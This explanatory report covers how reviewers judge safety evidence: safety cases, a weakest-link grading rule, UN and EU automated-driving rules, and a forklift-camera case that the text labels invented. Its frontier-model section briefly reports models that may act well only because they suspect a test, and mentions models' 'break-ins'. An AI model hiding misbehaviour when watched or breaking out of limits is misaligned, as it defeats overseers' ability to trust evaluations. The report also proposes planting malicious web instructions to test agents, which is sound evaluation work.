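Later work has mostly extended the search for dangerous events. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) describes a method that learns the distribution of risky events, generates new ones and reweights them to estimate a collision rate. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Liu and colleagues cite TeraSim, a simulator intended to uncover unsafe events that nobody knew to look for. Finding such an event lets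 engineers fix the fault behind it, but estimating its contribution to the crash rate still requires knowing how often it happens on real roads.

Developers can partly check a crash rate calculated from a traffic model by counting near misses, which are much more common than crashes. They should set aside some road recordings when building the model, then compare how often another car cuts in with less than a second to spare in those recordings and in the model's ordinary traffic. If the recordings contain twice as many of these cases per mile, the calculated crash rate is probably too low as well.

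## Judging whether the evidence supports the safety claim

When testing ends, the warehouse owner has results from the hall, the rig, the simulator and the warehouse itself, and the camera's maker says they show the camera is safe. Someone who did not run the tests should check whether the results support that claim. This reviewer might be the owner's safety engineer, an insurer or a public authority, and usually sees only the test records.

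### What a safety case contains

The maker would normally present its results as a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues build one from claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Their arguments use five standard steps: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, calculating a value in it, supporting it directly with evidence, and substituting a claim about something equivalent.

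Most test evidence depends on substituting one claim for another. The maker wants to make a claim about crossings in the warehouse, but makes one about crossings in the hall because it can stage those. The substitution is valid only if people are about as hard to recognise in the hall as in the warehouse. Bloomfield and colleagues call the justification for such a substitution a side claim. They often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, but say that a real safety case has to state and defend them. A reviewer should read the side claims first, because if they are false, even a good test doesn't support the claim the maker wants to make.

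The reviewer also needs enough records to reconstruct the tests. Singh and colleagues list six kinds: the scenarios, the equipment and software versions, the log of each run, the ground truth, any faults or attacks the testers introduced, and the approvals. Each helps prevent a different mistake. Without the software versions, for example, the reviewer could mistake a change in how the controller schedules its work for an improvement in recognition.

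The file should also include rejected runs. For example, testers might throw out 12 crossings because the walker set off too early, even though the camera missed three of those walkers. People in warehouses often set off too early, so those misses would make the remaining 400 clean crossings much less reassuring.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want the safety case to include the reasons it might be wrong, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as site video showing that the camera missed a worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the truck's camera could see the reflective markers on the walkers' helmets, nobody knows how well it would have detected the walkers without them. The maker can address that doubt by repeating some crossings without the markers, but if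 the camera missed a worker, the maker has to fix the camera or narrow the claim.

Someone can look for defeaters by writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. For the camera, the writer might point out that no child took part in the crossings and that nobody tested it with steam from a cleaning machine. The maker may not be able to fill every gap in the evidence, but an owner who knows about the gaps can decide whether to keep children out of the aisles.

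### The weakest-link rule

A long safety case can bury one bad link under a lot of good evidence. In June 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a rule to prevent this. The reviewer lists every kind of support that the claim cannot do without, grades each one, and lets the lowest grade cap the claim:

L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) is the set of supports it needs, and e(d) is the grade of support d. The reviewer chooses these supports from a list of fifteen that includes sensing, timing, containment and transfer to real use.

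| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Documented measurements for this claim, with records that a reviewer can check |
| Moderate | Documented and plausible, but validation, calibration or independent repetition is incomplete |
| Weak | Partial, based on a stand-in or undocumented settings, or disconnected from the conditions that matter in use |
| Absent | The evidence does not exist |

If the public record is too thin to tell, the reviewer marks the support "unclear" and treats it as absent when capping the claim.

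The reasoning is similar to a basic rule of probability. If a claim needs five assumptions to hold, the chance that all of them hold is no higher than the chance of the least likely one, and it can be much lower. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely will all hold only 59% of the time. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say that strong grades throughout do not prove the claim and that the rule does not give a probability of safety.

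The rule is most useful for deciding what to test next. If transfer from the hall to the warehouse is weak, another 10,000 simulated crossings will not raise the cap. If transfer and timing are both weak, the maker has to improve both to raise it.

A maker could cheat by leaving its worst support off the list. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues derive the list from the hazards, the possible attacks and any standards that apply, and do not let anyone remove a support because its grade is inconvenient. The reviewer should draw up their own list before seeing the maker's.

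### Four worked profiles

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four examples based on published test environments. They grade specified set-ups rather than commercial products and run no new experiments.

| What the testers ran | Claim that goes too far | Strong support | What holds the claim back | Cap | Claim that the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in the CARLA simulator | It can drive safely in a city | Control over scenarios | Timing and comparison with real roads are weak | Weak | It handled the recorded simulated scenarios |
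| An attack detector on the SWaT water plant | It will protect another plant | Recording, containment and network realism | Resemblance to attacks on the other plant is weak, as is transfer | Weak | It performed this way on SWaT's recorded attacks |
| A software agent with mock websites and tools | It is safe with real accounts | Recording and repeatability | Evidence that its permissions would contain it on real accounts is absent | Absent | It completed the tasks with the test tools |
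| A robot-arm policy in simulation | It can safely work beside people | Recording, control and number of runs | Contact forces, timing and resistance to attack are weak | Weak | It compares this way with other policies on ordinary tasks |

The driving claim fails partly because nobody measured how quickly the software runs on the car's own computer. The narrower claim, that the test is repeatable, gets only a moderate grade without a complete record of the maps and software versions, because a developer would also need that record to rerun the same test next year.

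In the water-plant example, real controllers and real attacks produced good recordings, but an attacker might reach a different plant by a different route. Even a narrow claim about the recorded attacks depends on correct attack labels, and SWaT's labels have known errors.

The software agent gets the worst verdict even though its test was tidy and repeatable. The testers let it use mock shops and tools but never found out whether permission checks would stop it from misusing a real account. A higher task score would not provide that evidence. To get it, the testers would have to give the agent dummy accounts with real permission checks and plant malicious instructions in the web pages it reads.

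One moderate grade in the robot example is easy to overrate. Paired real and simulated trials, like those in SIMPLER, show that the simulator ranks policies sensibly on ordinary tasks. They don't show how hard the arm presses when it touches a person, or whether a particular object in view could trigger dangerous behaviour that an attacker had hidden in the policy, so both questions need tests on the real arm.

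### Objections to the rule

The grades are judgements, and the rule bases the whole verdict on the lowest one. If one reviewer grades transfer as moderate and another as weak, they reach different conclusions from the same file. Singh and colleagues answer that a numerical score would suggest a precision that the evidence rarely has. They ask reviewers to record the criterion and source behind each grade so that others can challenge it. These records show where reviewers disagree but don't settle the disagreement. A cautious owner could have two people grade the file separately and then discuss only the lowest grades, which would take little time.

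Another objection is that a minimum ignores anything that compensates for a weakness. The truck may be safe despite weak evidence for the camera's recognition if it also has a laser scanner that cuts power to the drive when anything comes within 3 metres.

According to Singh and colleagues, adding a safety scanner to the truck changes the system, so the maker has to restate the safety claim and grade it again. The new claim depends on whether the scanner detects people, reacts in time and can stop the truck. It also still depends on the camera's recognition unless the scanner works without the camera. A scanner with its own relay would meet this condition, but a second program that reads the same camera picture would not, because glare could make both programs fail. The maker cannot count the safeguard as support for the claim until someone has tested it.

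This works well for safeguards but less well for evidence. Hall crossings, site video and drivers' reports have different faults, so if all three point the same way, the reviewer can reasonably be more confident than any one of them would justify. Singh and colleagues let a reviewer take this into account when setting a grade, but don't explain how. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose a method for automated driving that evaluates the support for each claim, both individually and in aggregate, as well as each piece of evidence. They describe it as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating overall confidence a research topic, and expect many reviewers to simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

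For now, the minimum grade is more useful as a warning than as a final verdict, and Singh and colleagues keep the full set of grades beside it. Their rule also does not specify what grade a decision needs. An owner might reasonably accept moderate evidence for a buzzer but not for a driverless truck.

### What vehicle regulators ask for

Road vehicles have the most detailed official rules on this kind of evidence. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under UN Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated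 Driving Systems*, 2026).

Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation binds carmakers everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the Global Technical Regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

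Both regulations move away from fixed pass marks. In a session report included in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure. According to UN News, the general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

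The maker has to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* makes clear that the maker must also show that its track and road tests are credible, as well as its simulators. That is sensible, because a badly run track test can mislead as much as a bad simulator.

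Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage, meaning how much of the intended operating conditions the tests represent. The maker must state its coverage method, metrics and targets, and the assessor checks whether the virtual, track and road results together cover enough to support the claims. A safety case counts as robust only if testing "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions beyond the intended ones. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. This goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which imply only that a mileage total is not enough by itself, because the maker must explain what its tests cover.

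The European Union's own regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, is more concrete about what makes a physical test credible. As adopted in 2022, the European Union text requires the following:

- The test site must match the intended operating conditions in features such as how slippery the road is.
- Dummies and other stand-ins must have the characteristics that matter to the vehicle's sensors.
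- If the maker modifies the system so that testers can test it, the modification must not affect the results.
- Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, including one in which a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h.
- The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape, which makes it harder for a maker to tune the car to a known script.
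- For conditions that nobody tested, the maker still has to show that the vehicle stays under control.

The minimum tests also cover false alarms. The car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The dark cylinders in the standard for driverless trucks would probably fail the rule on stand-ins if the vehicle relied on a camera like the forklift's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March.

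The United Nations regulation on driver assistance has an annex of principles for judging the credibility of simulators and other virtual test tools, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has written technical guidance on the same subject. ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, qualifies a virtual test environment by its performance, by the process used to develop it and by how testers use it. All three matter, because a simulator might reproduce a forklift's braking to within a few centimetres and come from carefully tested software, yet still be the wrong tool for finding out whether a camera recognises people.

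Without pass marks, two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, and the new rules do not yet prevent this. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of the UN working papers, lists a British paper from September that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement. The group responsible for testing still has open questions about how to check whether a safety case is suitable. Japan has raised the problem that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving an "end-to-end" system, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. A workshop on the consistent application of the rules met for the first time in October.

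Confirmatory tests let the assessor partly check the maker's account. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes letting the assessor choose scenarios from the system's description and the claims in its safety case, and run some of them in simulation if the tool is suitable. China's national standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027, also adds confirmatory tests. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN group in January that the country's regulation would follow the draft global text with more detailed provisions.

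A few tests can catch a badly wrong safety case but not a slightly wrong one. If the forklift camera missed 5% of people, it would still have a 36% chance of detecting everyone in 20 confirmatory crossings. An assessor with a small budget should therefore test the crossings that the maker's evidence covers least well.

### Pre-release tests of frontier models

There is no agreed standard for how realistic pre-release tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have to be. Developers choose their own measures and explain them in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model.

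OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra is one of the better examples, and parts of it resemble a safety case. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed coding tasks. An obvious defeater was that Astra might have behaved well because it suspected a test, so OpenAI left out the tasks that had made it suspicious.

Under the weakest-link rule, this evidence would probably get a moderate grade for the claim that severe misbehavior is less frequent in Astra than in Sol on tasks like these. The number of tasks is large, and an earlier replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misbehave more often than its predecessor. But the replays were not fully convincing, and a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The broader claim that Astra is safe to use on any company's network would get a weak grade at best, because replayed tasks cannot represent work that nobody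 has yet given an agent.

Another reader could reasonably grade this evidence differently, because developers and evaluators have not agreed on several basic points, including how convincing a simulated session has to be. A single pass mark for the realism win rate would not work, because the rate depends heavily on whether the test continues a real session or is invented throughout. A standard would have to specify the judge, the comparison sessions and the type of task before setting a pass mark.

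Nobody has settled how much evaluation awareness invalidates a result. OpenAI's check for suspicion was a reasonable response, but no rule required it, and another developer could report only the headline figure.

OpenAI's worst forecast was much less accurate than its typical one, so a developer that promises to keep a dangerous behaviour below some rate should say how large a forecast error its safety margin allows for.

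Finally, a carmaker has to convince an authority, while AI developers mostly assess their own models. OpenAI chose the measures in its system card, and Anthropic investigated its own models' break-ins before METR agreed to look at them. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but usually without the private records they would need to judge how realistic the developer's own tests were.

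Copying the vehicle rules would solve only part of this. A carmaker can list the roads, speeds and weather in which its car will drive, and an assessor can ask how much of the list the tests cover. A general chatbot has no such list, so an assessor can't work out what share of its uses has been tested. Logs from the previous model are the nearest substitute. Two features of the vehicle rules would still carry over easily. The developer could state its coverage targets before testing, and an outsider could choose some confirmatory scenarios that the developer has not seen.

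### The verdict on the forklift camera

The forklift camera operates in a narrow enough range of conditions that we can grade all of them. The whole case is invented, including the test results in this table.

| Support | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of lit aisles | 400 crossings by 100 people, none missed | Moderate |
| Coverage of the dim loading bay | 400 crossings by the same people, 6 missed | Moderate |
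| Ground truth | Ceiling cameras in the hall, laser scanners on site | Strong |
| Timing | 10,000 stop commands on the rig, all within 0.3 seconds | Strong |
| Braking | 30 stops with different loads, all within 1.5 metres | Strong |
| False stops | 6 in 520 hours of shadow operation | Strong |
| Driver behaviour | Four-week trial with 12 drivers at reduced speed | Moderate |
| Transfer from hall to warehouse | Average recognition distance of 7.5 metres in the hall and 6 metres on site | Weak |

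Coverage is only moderate because no child took part and just 16 of the 400 crossings in normal light involved someone crouching. The false-stop rate meets the owner's limit of one per 40-hour week, since its 95% upper bound is about one every 44 hours.

The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not whether the result is good. Evidence from the loading bay is about as sound as evidence from the aisles, but it counts against the camera. After adjusting for repeated crossings by the same people, six misses in 400 give an upper limit of about 3.2% on the miss rate. With 20 crossings a year in the bay, and a 30% chance that a miss there injures someone, that could mean 0.19 injuries a year, which is more than the 0.1 the owner accepts for the whole warehouse.

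In the lit aisles, the hall result on its own would barely support a miss rate below 1%, and it may not transfer to the site. Suppose recognition distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the camera misses anyone it has not recognised by 2.4 metres. The hall average of 7.5 metres then gives a miss rate of about 0.03%, and the site average of 6 metres gives 0.8%. Because the site average comes from 25 crossings, it is accurate only to within 0.6 metres, so the miss rate on site could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Even this range is optimistic, since nobody has checked that the shortest recognition distances fit the same normal distribution as the rest.

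The reviewer should therefore reject the original claim that the camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 people who step into a truck's path in this warehouse. The bay results count against the claim, and support for it in the aisles is weak at best, because the evidence that the test results carry over to the aisles is weak.

The evidence does support a more modest claim:

*In the lit aisles, with adults on foot and trucks travelling at up to 3 metres per second, people are less likely to be hit with the camera connected than without it. The miss rate on site is not yet known.*

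This claim doesn't depend on the hall. During shadow operation, the camera missed one of the 23 people that the laser scanners detected, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. Even at that rate, it would signal in time for almost four people in five. It would then fail to make the aisles safer only if drivers relied on it so heavily that a missed person became more than four times as likely to be hurt. That seems unlikely because approach speeds barely changed in the field trial, although the drivers were going slower than usual and knew that a supervisor was watching. The evidence on driver behaviour now has the lowest grade on the list, so the claim can be rated no higher than moderate.

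The owner can connect the camera on these terms, but should keep the existing speed limits, mirrors and marked walkways, because nobody has shown that the camera could replace them. The camera can stay on in the loading bay, where it will still detect most people, but the bay also needs better lamps or a gate.

To make the original claim for the lit aisles, the maker would have to repeat the hall crossings with walkers who wear the site's work clothes and do picking tasks, until the average recognition distance falls to about 6 metres. Another 400 crossings without a miss would then be much better evidence.

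The owner should withdraw approval if any of the following happens:

- The scanners detect three people in the lit aisles within a year whom the camera missed. This would not disprove the modest claim, but a camera with a 1% miss rate would do so badly in only about one year in twenty.
- Drivers' average approach speed rises by 0.2 metres per second above its level during shadow operation, which would suggest that they are leaving the braking to the camera.
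- False stops exceed one a week for a month, or someone finds a lens covered.
- A truck with a working camera injures someone in the lit aisles.
- The maker changes the recognition model, or the owner moves the camera, changes the lighting or lets customers into the aisles. Approval then lapses until the testers have repeated the tests that the change affects.

With only three misses in a year, evidence accumulates slowly, so the owner should also log the smallest gap between truck and person at every crossing. Research that the European Commission presented in October gives some reason to expect this to work. In a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Nobody has shown the same for forklifts, but logging the gaps would take little extra work because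 the scanners already record the distances.

Approval should also have an end date. Under the EU's vehicle rules, a maker's safety-management certificate lasts three years, and losing it can end the vehicle's approval. One year would suit the camera better, because less evidence supports it. The owner should name one person who can take the trucks out of service on any of these grounds, and that person should not be the manager whose bonus depends on how many pallets the trucks move.
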